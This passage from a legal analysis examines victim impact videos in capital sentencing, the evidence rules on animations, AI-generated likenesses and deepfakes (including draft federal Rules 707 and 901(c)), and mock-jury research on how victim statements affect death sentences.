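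The case then went back to a lower court to decide whether the mistake had mattered. In *Pedro Salazar v. The State of Texas* (2003), Baird found that it had, vacated the sentence and ordered a new punishment hearing. Under the Texas rule, a court that cannot tell whether an error affected the outcome must treat it as harmful. Horcasitas had a harder task because his lawyer had not objected. Salazar's lawyer objected only after the jury had seen the video, but the judges accepted that a lawyer cannot properly object to an exhibit he has never seen.

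### Kelly and the fight over Enya

Douglas Kelly murdered 19-year-old Sara Weir. At the penalty phase of his California trial, her mother testified, and the prosecutor played a 20-minute video the mother had made from photographs and home footage. She narrated it calmly, with Enya playing in the background for much of it. The video showed Sara swimming, riding horses and singing "You Light Up My Life" with a school group. Near the end, it showed her grave marker and then people on horseback in Alberta, which her mother called the "kind of heaven" where Sara belonged.

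In *People v. Kelly* (2007), the California Supreme Court upheld the death sentence. Unlike the judge in *Salazar*, the trial judge had watched the video before ruling on it. Only one witness had testified about the family's loss, so the video did not add to already repetitive testimony. It covered Sara's whole life without dwelling on her childhood, contained no call for vengeance, and did not describe the murder.

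The justices also surveyed videos from other cases, including *People v. Prince*, decided in California earlier the same year, and *United States v. Sampson*, in which a federal judge in Massachusetts had kept a montage from the jury.

| Case | Length | Content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whittlesey* (Maryland, 1995) | 90 seconds | Victim playing the piano | Allowed |
| *Hicks* (Arkansas, 1997) | 14 minutes | About 160 photographs, narrated by the victim's brother | Allowed |
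| *Salazar* (Texas, 2002) | 17 minutes | About 140 photographs, with Enya and Celine Dion | Wrongly admitted |
| *Kelly* (California, 2007) | 20 minutes | Photographs and home footage, mother's narration, Enya | Allowed |
| *Prince* (California, 2007) | 25 minutes | Television interview with the victim, no music | Allowed |
| *Sampson* (Massachusetts, 2004) | 27 minutes | 200 photographs, "evocative contemporary music" | Excluded |

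The length of the videos explains little about the rulings. The *Prince* video ran eight minutes longer than the one in *Salazar*, but it was a polite studio interview about the victim's acting and music, and the California justices thought it would interest few people who had not known her. The *Salazar* video set photographs of a baby to a love song, which is much more emotional. The number of photographs does not explain the rulings either, since the *Hicks* video had more than the one in *Salazar*. The Arkansas judge in *Hicks* had reviewed the video carefully before the jury saw it, which probably helped.

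The most useful rule for synthetic likenesses comes from *Kelly*, in which the California Supreme Court wrote that a video must "factually and realistically portray the victim's life and character" and must not be a "staged and contrived presentation". Trial judges should also exclude irrelevant background music and editing techniques that heighten the emotion. By that standard, the Enya music and the footage of riders in Alberta were doubtful. The court did not decide whether the trial judge should have cut them, because it held that they could not have affected the verdict. The footage of Sara's school performance fit the standard better, because her shyness while singing showed what she was like.

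The best argument in any of the cases for showing video is that Sara's demeanor was, as the court wrote, "something words alone could not capture". Her mother could have told the jurors that Sara was shy, but the video let them see it for themselves and judge whether her mother had described her fairly. An AI-generated likeness would not allow that check, because if it lowered its eyes and hesitated, those gestures would come from the software or from whoever wrote the instructions. The jury would learn only how somebody wished to portray her.

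### The Supreme Court declines to step in

Kelly and another California prisoner, Samuel Zamudio, asked the Supreme Court to review their cases. Zamudio's jury had seen a video of 118 photographs of the elderly couple he murdered, ending with their grave markers. The Court refused in November 2008, leaving the sentences in place without deciding whether the videos were constitutional.

Stevens criticized both the videos and *Payne* itself. He wrote that adding music, photographs or footage to victim impact evidence quickly makes the risk of unfair prejudice "overwhelming". He also argued, more convincingly, that the pictures had no direct bearing on how the murders had affected the families, because they showed events from long before the murders. A defender of *Payne* can answer that a loss is hard to grasp without knowing what was lost, but that justifies showing a few pictures much better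 than it justifies showing 118.

Breyer (2008), in *Kelly v. California*, viewed the film more favorably but still wanted to hear the case. He called it "poignant, tasteful, artistic, and, above all, moving", and accepted that it would help a jury understand the harm. He was concerned about the music, the mother's voiceover and the scenes without Sara or her family, which gave jurors little or no information about the crime but still moved them. Souter, who had trusted trial judges to control inflammatory evidence in his *Payne* concurrence, would also have taken Kelly's case.

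Breyer and the California justices disagree less than the outcomes suggest. Both had doubts about the same closing scene and the same music, but they differed on how much these mattered. The California court could be less concerned because it was asking whether the error had changed a verdict. The dispute over music continued in the California Supreme Court's *People v. Verdugo*. According to one opinion in that case, music "rarely if ever has informational content" of use to a capital jury. That seems slightly too strong given Sara Weir's solo, though it is fair when the music is only a soundtrack.

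### Real events and their limits

*State v. Rose*, which the Arizona panel used as its standard for judging the Pelkey video, fits this pattern. The Arizona Supreme Court allowed graveside photographs of the murdered officer's children, though they must have been painful to look at. The photographs showed actual harm caused by the murder, so Stevens's complaint applies less to them than to any baby picture.

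Even when footage is genuine, a court still has to ask whether the selection gives a false picture, how heavily the video was produced, and whether the family's testimony has already covered the same ground. Authenticity alone does not explain what courts admit, since the photographs in *Salazar* and *Rose* were equally real. The court also has to watch the video before deciding and let the defense watch it too. The Texas judge and the Pelkey hearing both fell short in this respect.

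A carefully made likeness could pass most of these tests. For example, a family's lawyer might give the defense a two-minute video a month ahead, with no music or childhood scenes, in which an AI-generated version of an adult victim quietly says what his job meant to him. The video would be shorter and less emotional than the one in *Kelly*. Its only serious defect would be that the victim never said those words, which should be enough to exclude it under *Kelly*'s requirement of a factual and realistic portrait.

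### Speaking as the victim

None of the tribute videos attributed new words to the dead person. The nearest precedent for doing so is a prosecutor's closing argument in *Drayden v. White* (2000), a murder case reviewed by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The prosecutor delivered a monologue in the victim's voice. The judges called this misconduct because he had in effect invented a character and testified as him, and had blurred his role, which was to represent the public rather than a victim seeking revenge.

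The court upheld the conviction despite the prosecutor's impersonation of the victim, because the performance had not made the trial fundamentally unfair. The Arizona panel applied much the same standard to the Pelkey video and reached the opposite result. One reason may be that juries do not explain their decisions, whereas Judge Lang praised the invented speech aloud. Another is that the impersonation was much easier to see through. Jurors were watching the same lawyer who had been arguing the State's case, so however distasteful they found the act, they could hardly have mistaken his words for the dead man's. An AI-generated likeness removes that safeguard by supplying the victim's face and voice.

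In *People v. Nye* (1969), the defendant offered a film in mitigation that involved a paid professional actor, and the California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude it. The court reused *Nye*'s phrase "staged and contrived presentation" in *Kelly*, explaining that the rules on relevance are similar for both sides, so a family cannot expect more freedom to dramatize than the defendant has. Wales used an on-screen figure instead of an actor to play her brother, Pelkey, and it looked far more like him than any actor could.

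## Rules for illustrative exhibits and for AI-made evidence

Stacey Wales showed her video to a judge at a sentencing, where almost none of the evidence rules apply. A prosecutor would have to satisfy several of those rules to show the same video to a trial jury. Lawyers have long made exhibits such as scale models, diagrams and computer animations, so judges already had ways of handling such exhibits when AI video arrived. A federal committee has spent about three years working on rules specifically for AI, but none has taken effect.

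### Proof or illustration

If the camera above the shop's till had failed on the night of the robbery, the prosecutor might have hired an animator to recreate the crime from the clerk's account. Before ruling on the animation, the judge would need to know how the prosecutor wanted the jury to use it.

If the prosecutor offers the animation as proof of what happened, it must first satisfy Rule 401, under which evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The clerk's testimony that the robber limped would meet this low standard if the defendant limps. But the animator was not in the shop, so a limp in the animation adds nothing to the clerk's testimony. The prosecutor would also have to authenticate the animation under Rule 901, which is easy if he or she claims only that it depicts the clerk's account and impossible if he or she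 claims that it records the robbery. Even then, the judge could exclude it under Rule 403 because jurors might remember it as though they had watched the crime.

A sensible prosecutor would therefore offer the animation as an illustrative aid. Under Rule 107, in force since December 2024, a federal judge may allow an aid unless the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs its usefulness in helping jurors understand the evidence or argument. The test resembles Rule 403's but replaces probative value with usefulness. It also omits needless repetition as a ground for exclusion, since an aid is supposed to repeat other evidence.

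Jurors may not take an aid into the jury room unless all the parties agree or the judge finds good cause. If they could replay the animation during deliberations, they might rely on it more than on the clerk's testimony, which they cannot replay. The parties must put the aid in the record when practicable, so that an appeals court can see what the jury saw.

An earlier draft of Rule 107 required advance notice to the other side. After lawyers objected, the committee dropped the requirement and let each judge decide whether to impose it. The objection was reasonable, since disclosure can reveal a lawyer's strategy, but the lack of guaranteed notice is a weakness for animation and AI video. A lawyer can check a bar chart in a minute but may need days to work out what an animator has invented.

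Rule 107 applies only in federal courts, and most homicide cases are in state courts. The Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) was drafting its own Rule 107 in January 2025, and the Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) had the subject on its agenda in December 2025. In states without such a rule, judges rely on their state's versions of Rules 401, 403 and 901 and on earlier decisions.

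### The animation in Commonwealth v. Serge

One of the best-known of those decisions is the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006). Michael Serge, a former police officer, shot and killed his wife, Jennifer, at their home in 2001 and claimed she had come at him with a knife. Prosecutors believed he had staged the scene to look like self-defense. They showed the jury a computer animation of how they thought the shooting had happened, based on the opinions of a pathologist and a state trooper who had reconstructed the scene. The jury convicted Serge of first-degree murder.

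The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the use of the animation. Prosecutors had to show that it was relevant and that it fairly and accurately depicted the experts' testimony, and its probative value had to outweigh any unfair prejudice. Before the trial, the judge ruled on the animation and told prosecutors to leave out anything inflammatory. The version jurors saw had no sound, no facial expressions and hardly any lifelike movement. The judge also instructed them that it only illustrated the experts' opinions and was no better than the testimony and data behind it.

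The court distinguished an animation, which illustrates a conclusion a witness has already reached, from a simulation, in which a computer draws the conclusion from data. A simulation is substantive evidence, so the side offering it must show that the science is sound. The requirements for an animation are less strict because the defense can cross-examine the witness whose opinion it shows. If Serge's lawyer thought the animation put Jennifer in the wrong position, he could ask the pathologist why.

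Serge also complained that he could not afford an animation of his own. The court was not persuaded, and AI has since made such exhibits much cheaper for both sides. But AI also makes it easy to add the face, voice and expressions that the Serge animation lacked, which are the features most likely to stir jurors' emotions without informing them.

### AI media under the ordinary rules

In the Washington murder case *State v. Puloka*, Judge McCullough rejected the AI-enhanced video under existing law. Washington courts require that the relevant experts generally accept a new scientific technique before a jury sees its results, and forensic video analysts had not accepted the defense's editing tool. A prosecution expert found that the enhanced version contained about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so most of them would have come from the software. The defense was in a weaker position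 than the prosecutors in *Serge* because no witness could explain why the tool had drawn any particular detail the way it did.

Judge Kolakowski ended the suit in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* without a deepfake rule, using the court's existing powers over parties who submit false evidence. She was somewhat lucky, since a more careful forger could have altered the metadata and left her with little besides an impression that the speaker was robotic.

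If a lawyer wanted to show a federal jury an avatar like the one Jerome Dewald played to the New York appeals judges, Rule 107 would probably apply, because it covers aids to understanding argument as well as evidence. But an avatar of a smiling stranger seems unlikely to help jurors understand an employment dispute.

New York's highest court has also considered deepfakes when applying the ordinary authentication rule. In *Matter of M.S.*, as FindLaw describes it, one side offered video clips without the original camera feed and could not account for a significant part of the chain of custody, the history of who had held the files. The court found this inadequate to authenticate the clips, reasoning that a forger can easily include real details of people and places, so a clip that matches known facts may still be fake.

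These results support Riana Pfefferkorn's argument in *Deepfakes in the Courtroom* (2020) that courts already have sufficient tools. Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, reports that she still holds that view. Others want new rules. In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, Grossman and Grimm (2025) distinguish material that its proponent admits is AI-made from material whose origin is in dispute. They have urged the federal committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, to adopt a rule for each, and the committee has drafted both.

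### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 707, the draft rule for acknowledged AI, covers machines that do the work of expert witnesses. Under the existing Rule 702, an expert's opinion must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. If the expert used AI to reach the opinion, the judge examines that too. But a party might instead call a technician who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. Furman explains that Rule 702 does not clearly cover that case, so an unreliable program might escape the scrutiny that a human expert would face.

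Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025, with the Justice Department dissenting, to seek public comment on a version of the rule. The committee's example was an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The draft text quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's standards if that rule would have covered the same evidence from a witness. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

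The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers at the January 15 hearing were skeptical. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free-market causes, shared the rule's aims but argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would encourage unreliable evidence, presumably because lawyers would read a rule for AI evidence without experts as permission not to call an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the proposal, arguing in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often functions like expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee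 that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, but disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert. The committee's redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. The redraft also requires reasonable notice to the other side.

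That should answer much of the foundation's complaint. But the expert might appear only before the judge, to get the output admitted, and the jury might then see the output at trial without hearing from the expert. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of corporate and defense lawyers, asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether an opponent could meaningfully test such evidence with no expert to cross-examine. In its draft note, the committee acknowledges the difficulty and suggests that judges consider a limiting instruction that machines make mistakes.

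On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. It agreed that the redraft would need a second round of public comment, but chose to consult technology experts in the fall first, partly to help it decide whether the rule is needed at all.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The other draft, Rule 901(c), covers recordings that one side calls deepfakes. Under the ordinary rule, a witness who recognizes the voice on a recording can usually authenticate it. That testimony is less reliable when a good fake could fool the witness. But if a party could force a hearing just by alleging that a recording is a deepfake, anyone facing a damaging video would do so.

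Under the draft, the party challenging an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it, wholly or partly, with generative AI. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, a witness's knowledge will not ordinarily be enough to do this. The challenger must normally give notice before trial.

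With the *Mendones* videos, for example, the defendants could have met the first step by pointing to the metadata mismatch that Kolakowski noticed. The plaintiffs would then have needed stronger evidence than their own word, such as the original phone or the witness in person.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed listing the kinds of facts that could satisfy the first step. They include anomalous metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody and a party's known use of AI tools. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that at most two of the eight items concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The others concern the file's history and the surrounding facts. This emphasis seems sensible because forgeries are improving, but it favors parties who can afford to keep good records and hire someone to examine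 them.

The committee has held the draft back because courts have reported few disputes of this kind. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in January 2026 and received 931 responses. Fifteen judges, or 1.6 percent, said that a litigant had challenged an item as a deepfake, and most of the fifteen had seen this only once. The survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and nobody has established that the informant used AI. The committee learned of the case from one judge's survey response.

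Judges could do much of this without a new rule. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article on national security cases, recommends that judges hold a hearing well before trial and let the jury decide a disputed item's authenticity only if the item first passes the Rule 403 test. This would keep an inflammatory fake from the jury more often than Rule 901 alone would. But each judge would still have to decide how much evidence of fakery should trigger a hearing, which the first step of Rule 901(c) would settle.

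### The October 2026 meeting

The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026, and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta told the judges that people cannot distinguish recent models' output from authentic material. Both work for companies that make such models, so they probably know the technology well, but a lawyer's forecast about detection is less reliable than a measurement.

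Rule 901(c) was still an unapproved working draft after the meeting, according to Brinsa's account five days later. Rule 707 was no closer to adoption. The federal judiciary had not included either rule in the proposals it put out for comment that August. The only evidence rules on that list were 104 and 902, according to U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). The parent committee, which approves proposals for publication, next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

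In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that Rule 707, whatever its final form, was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The rule may never take effect, as Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project amid complaints about burdens on litigators and trouble defining AI.

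### Louisiana and Canada

Louisiana moved faster by regulating lawyers. Under Act 250, in force since August 2025, a lawyer in a civil case must use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that an item was false or artificially manipulated breaches a duty to the court by offering it without disclosing that fact. The law gives lawyers a reason to question a client who brings them a suspiciously favorable recording. It sets no rules for how judges should handle AI material once a lawyer has disclosed it.

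Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. The text was due in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026). *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the Council released guidance for the federal judiciary on AI tools and deepfakes in October.

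The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance is not binding and relies on existing principles. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that it treats both deepfakes and false claims that evidence is fake as dangers. One of its examples is *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage. An American judge would reach the same result under the first step of draft Rule 901(c).

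### A likeness like Pelkey's at trial

Suppose prosecutors had offered Wales's video to the jury at Horcasitas's trial, in a court that follows the federal rules. The jury had to decide whether Horcasitas acted in self-defense and, if not, how culpable he was. Whether Pelkey would have forgiven him has no bearing on either question, so the video's central message would fail Rule 401's relevance test.

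When a defendant in a homicide case claims that the victim attacked first, the prosecution may respond with evidence that the victim was peaceable. A prosecutor might make a better argument by offering the video as such evidence, since the figure on the screen seems gentle. But Wales wrote its lines and software produced its manner, so its gentleness does not make it any more probable that Pelkey was gentle. If Wales knew her brother to be peaceful, she could testify to that and face questions about it. The hearsay rule is also an obstacle, because it generally bars a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that what it asserts is true. The video is such a statement if it is offered as evidence of Wales's own beliefs.

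The video would pass Rule 901 if prosecutors openly offered it as an AI production by the victim's sister, but not if they offered it as a statement by Pelkey. A defense lawyer should therefore insist that prosecutors say exactly what they claim the video is before it plays.

Even if the likeness had some relevance, a court would probably exclude it under Rule 403. The jury would watch the dead man appear to speak, in a case that depended partly on how he had behaved, and would learn almost nothing about the shooting.

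Prosecutors would do best to use AI only to illustrate testimony. If a witness described Pelkey walking toward Horcasitas and throwing up his hands, an animation could help jurors follow the distances and timing. A judge might well allow one under Rule 107 if it used plain figures, as the animation in *Serge* more or less did. Giving the figure Pelkey's face would not make the distances clearer, and the animator would have to choose an expression for it. Whether he looked angry or frightened could matter a lot to a claim of self-defense, and the witness might not remember how he looked. If the figure also spoke words that no witness had heard, it would no longer illustrate the evidence.

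The draft rules on AI evidence would add very little. Rule 707 covers output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and "I believe in forgiveness" is not an expert opinion. The rule might apply if a family had a language model predict the victim's views from his old messages and offered the result as a reliable prediction. The family would then need to show that the method worked, which would be extremely difficult because nobody can check the prediction against what the victim would have said.

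Draft Rule 901(c) is written for cases where the two sides disagree about whether AI made the item, but here they agree that it did. If a judge applied the draft anyway, Horcasitas could meet the first step by quoting the video's disclosure. Prosecutors could then meet the second by proving that the video was AI-made, as they had claimed. A duty like Louisiana's would not help Horcasitas either, because the prosecutors would have disclosed the manipulation.

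### The same likeness at sentencing

After a conviction, most of the objections that worked at trial are no longer available, because the rules behind them do not apply under Rule 1101(d). Adopting the draft AI rules would not change this, because they would be part of the same body of rules, and the revised Rule 707 expressly concerns evidence presented "at Trial".

Even if a judge chose to apply Rule 401, the objection that forgiveness is irrelevant would be much weaker, because a sentencing judge may consider whether the family forgives the defendant.

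That leaves due process, which requires reasonably reliable information and was the Arizona panel's basis for vacating Horcasitas's sentence. Some sentencings have additional protection, as Salazar's did under the Texas evidence rules. The federal death penalty statute sets aside the trial rules but lets a judge exclude information if the danger of unfair prejudice outweighs its probative value. This test is stricter than Rule 403, which requires the danger to "substantially" outweigh the probative value. A likeness would be harder to admit at a federal capital sentencing than at an ordinary federal sentencing.

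A judge in an ordinary case can still use the trial rules' precautions. Even without a new rule about AI, Judge Lang could have required the family to submit any video a week ahead and send the defense a copy.

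## Mock-jury experiments on victim impact statements

Psychologists have run dozens of experiments that bear on Justice O'Connor's guess in *Payne* that the grandmother's words inflamed the jurors no more than the crime itself had. Most concern the death penalty, and usually only some of the volunteers hear from the victim's family. In some experiments, the family's statement more than tripled the share of votes for death, and in others it made no difference.

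### Early experiments with students

Luginbuhl and Burkhead (1995), in *Victim Impact Evidence in a Capital Trial*, gave 99 students at North Carolina State University a written report of a murder and told them the defendant had been convicted. The students read summaries of both sides' arguments about the penalty, and some then read a statement about how the death had affected the victim's family. Deise and Paternoster (2013), in *More Than a "Quick Glimpse of the Life"*, report that 51 percent of those who read the statement voted for death, compared with 20 percent of those who did not. If about half the students read the statement, the true difference could plausibly be from 13 to 49 percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence of an effect than of its size.

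O'Connor's reasoning implies that a victim impact statement should add little when the crime is horrible enough by itself. Luginbuhl and Burkhead tested moderately and severely aggravated versions of the murder, and the statement increased votes for death in both.

The statement had its strongest effect on students who already favored capital punishment. Courts remove people from capital juries if their views would prevent them from following the law on the death penalty, a screening called death qualification. Real capital juries may therefore contain more of the people whom these statements move. Later research is divided, and some experimenters have found that death qualification does not explain their results.

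In 1999 Bryan Myers and Jack Arbuthnot published one of the few experiments in which the volunteers deliberated. They assigned 416 psychology students to mock juries and showed them an hour-long video of a murder trial, with either strong or weak evidence of guilt. Juries that convicted went on to a short penalty hearing, with or without victim impact evidence. Deise and Paternoster report that the victim impact evidence made no difference to the sentences students chose before deliberating. After deliberation, they report, 67 percent of the students who had voted guilty and seen this evidence chose death, compared with 30 percent of those who had voted guilty without seeing it.

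If that result is right, experiments without deliberation could miss much of the effect, because jurors may persuade one another that the family's loss warrants a death sentence. But students on the same jury influence each other, so 416 of them give much less independent evidence than 416 people deciding alone. Only the juries that convicted went on to the penalty hearing, which left even fewer to compare.

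In 2002, Myers and Arbuthnot worked with Steven Lynn on another experiment, which varied the harm a witness described and the witness's demeanor. Mock jurors recommended death more often when the witness described more severe harm, according to Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions*. The effect of victim impact statements may therefore not be entirely prejudice, since *Payne* allows jurors to consider how much harm a murder did.

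### A real hearing on video

Raymond Paternoster and Jerome Deise ran the most realistic of these experiments, first published in 2011 as *A Heavy Thumb on the Scale*. They telephoned people drawn at random from a city's list of about 250,000 potential jurors and screened them as a court would for a capital case. The 135 adults who qualified read a three-page account of the killing of a police officer, then watched a video of the actual penalty hearing that lasted about three and a half hours. The version shown to 73 of them included 15 to 20 minutes of testimony from the officer's sister. The researchers cut her testimony from the version shown to the other 62.

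The sister was visibly upset and lost her composure at one point. She said her brother had loved God, his family and police work, and she described how his daughter sat in front of his picture and told him about school. She also asked the jury for "a just punishment for an unjustifiable death".

About 62 percent of the mock jurors who saw her testify would have voted for death, compared with 17 percent of those who did not. The groups were small, but the true difference for this hearing is very probably at least 30 percentage points. Both groups held similar views of the police and of capital punishment in general, so the testimony seems to have changed which sentence people wanted for this defendant without changing their broader opinions.

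The result is impressive, but it comes from one witness in one case. The volunteers also answered questions about their emotions and the victim's family before they gave a sentence, which may have led those who had seen the sister to dwell on her. They also decided without deliberating as a group.

### Sympathy and anger

Bandes and Salerno describe several ways a sister's grief could lead people to choose a death sentence. Sympathy makes people want to help, and a juror who feels sorry for a family can do little for them except impose a severe punishment. Anger makes people want to blame and punish. It also makes them more certain and less careful with information, and they may dismiss evidence in the defendant's favor. Sadness tends to make people think more carefully and feel less certain and more helpless, so it should increase sentences less.

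Paternoster and Deise measured sympathy and empathy for the officer and his family on a combined scale, with scores running from 12 to 35. People who had watched the sister averaged 30.5, and the others averaged 18.5. Of those who had watched her, 85 percent felt angry and 77 percent felt vengeful, compared with 24 and 22 percent of the others. About 60 percent of those who had watched her thought a death sentence would greatly help the family recover, twice the share in the other group.

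People with more sympathy were also more likely to vote for death, and the 2011 paper concluded that sympathy and empathy for the family accounted for part of the testimony's effect. That is plausible but hard to establish from this experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned only the testimony, not people's emotions. The two groups' sympathy scores barely overlapped, so sympathy would correlate with votes for death even if the testimony had worked entirely by making people angry.

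Nuñez, Myers and colleagues (2017) ran a better test of anger in *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements*. They showed 581 death-qualified people the penalty phase of a capital trial with an angry statement, a sad one or none. Only the angry statement increased death sentences. Participants who became angry during the trial were also more likely to choose death, while those who became sad were not. The angry statement led people to rate the mitigating evidence, which favors a lighter sentence, as less important to their decisions. This closely fits Bandes and Salerno's account of anger.

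The two experiments can be reconciled because listeners may feel a different emotion from the one a speaker expresses. The officer's sister sounds more sorrowful than angry in the passages that Deise and Paternoster quote, yet her statement was followed by a huge rise in votes for death. Jurors who hear about a girl talking to her dead father's picture may well become furious with the man who killed him. On the evidence so far, jurors' anger predicts a death sentence better than their sadness does, and a court cannot tell how angry they will become just by checking whether the witness sounds angry.

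Real statements contain more sorrow than anger. *The Heterogeneity of Victim Impact Statements* (Myers, Nuñez and colleagues, 2018) analyzed transcripts from capital trials. About a third of the witnesses mentioned the defendant, but they rarely spoke of vengeance or recommended a punishment, according to *Letting Them Speak*, Palo Alto University's summary of the research. The emotional language was no more intense than in newspapers or novels. This is some evidence that the typical statement isn't inflammatory, although transcripts don't capture sobbing.

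### Stronger and weaker statements

If a court is going to hear from the family anyway, it may be more useful to ask how much more effect a powerful statement has than a restrained one. Skorinko and colleagues tested this in four online experiments, analyzing answers from 794 of the 881 people they recruited. Everyone read at least one victim impact statement, and the researchers varied how fully it described the harm.

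In three of the experiments, the volunteers read about a murder, then read statements by the victim's fiancée and father. In the weaker version, the fiancée said only that the couple had planned to marry, and the father said he was devastated and having trouble keeping up at work. In the stronger version, the fiancée explained how the murder had destroyed her plans for the future. The father described the damage to his and his wife's work and mental health, and said he would never get over the death. The stronger statements made no difference to the sentence in the first experiment, but in two later ones they raised the share of volunteers choosing the death penalty from 30 to 43 percent and from 25 to 41 percent.

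The explanation for those increases is less clear, because harsher sentences did not reliably accompany greater empathy for the family or a poorer view of the defendant. In the first experiment, the stronger statements made the defendant seem slightly more culpable (6.31 against 6.05 on a seven-point scale) and increased empathy for the family, but people did not choose death more often. In the last experiment, people chose death more often without feeling more empathy for the family or holding the defendant more responsible. Skorinko and colleagues reported no measure of anger, the most promising explanation, so it remains untested here. The two increases were also barely statistically significant, and there was no increase in the first experiment, which used the same murder and statements.

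The remaining experiment involved an armed robbery in which the victim survived a gunshot. The volunteers read the victim's statement before deciding whether the defendant was guilty, which a real jury would not normally do. Of those who read the stronger statement, 46 percent found him guilty, compared with 27 percent of those who read the weaker one. How badly the victim suffered has no bearing on whether this defendant was the robber, so the increase in guilty verdicts is a much clearer case of unfair prejudice than an increase in sentence length would be. The result supports the ordinary practice of keeping victim impact statements until after the verdict.

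Lawyers' appeals to consider another person's perspective did little to offset the effect of victim impact statements. Skorinko and colleagues asked some volunteers to imagine themselves as the defendant, the victim or both. In one experiment, people who imagined being the defendant found him a little less culpable than people given no prompt, but the prompts never changed the sentence.

A victim impact statement that describes only mild harm may help the defendant. In a 2003 robbery experiment by Janice Nadler and Mary Rose, summarized by Skorinko and colleagues, people gave harsher sentences after reading about severe emotional harm than after reading about mild harm. But the sentences after severe harm did not differ from those given with no statement. One explanation is that people already assume a robbery is traumatic, and lower their estimate of the harm when the victim describes little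 distress.

### Experiments that found little or nothing

Dramatic results are not typical. In 2004, Myers and colleagues gave written summaries of a murder case to 294 adults eligible for a capital jury, whom they recruited in train stations and airports in central California. Death was recommended by 60 percent of those who saw no victim impact statement and 58.5 percent of those who saw one that used dehumanizing language about the defendant. The figure fell to 34 percent when the statement also humanized the victim, the opposite of what critics of such evidence would predict. The language did not change how much compassion people felt for the defendant.

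*The Effects of Impact Statements on Jurors' Decisions* (West, Boppre and colleagues, 2019) tested victim impact statements, about what the victim's death had meant to others, and execution impact statements, about what the defendant's death would mean. Neither kind strongly influenced mock jurors' decisions. The strength of the evidence for and against a death sentence and the jurors' perceptions of the defendant mattered much more. A poor view of the defendant can therefore lead to a harsher sentence, but victim impact statements probably do little to create that view.

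The following table gives the share voting for death where the researchers' figures are available.

| Experiment | Volunteers | Comparison | Votes for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luginbuhl and Burkhead | 99 students | Written statement or none | 51% against 20% |
| Myers and Arbuthnot (1999) | 416 students on mock juries | Victim impact evidence at a filmed hearing, or none | 67% against 30% after deliberation |
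| Myers and colleagues (2004) | 294 travelers | Two kinds of written statement or none | 58.5% and 34% against 60% |
| Paternoster and Deise (2011) | 135 potential jurors | Real testimony on video or none | 62% against 17% |
| Skorinko and colleagues, third experiment | 227 people, mostly online | Stronger or weaker written statements | 43% against 30% |
| Skorinko and colleagues, fourth experiment | 153 people, mostly online | Stronger or weaker written statements | 41% against 25% |

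The table makes the evidence look more consistent than it is, because experiments that found no effect often have no striking percentages to quote. In *The impact of victim impact statements on legal decisions*, Kunst, de Groot and colleagues (2021) searched 21 databases and found 36 studies, 31 of them experiments. They judged it too early for firm conclusions. Skorinko and colleagues counted 24 experiments on the death penalty in that review, of which only 7 found that victim impact statements increased death sentences. They counted 7 on other sentences, of which 5 found harsher punishment. No explanation or condition, such as the juror's mood or the harm described, made a consistent difference across studies, partly because researchers had rarely tested the same explanation or condition twice with the same outcome.

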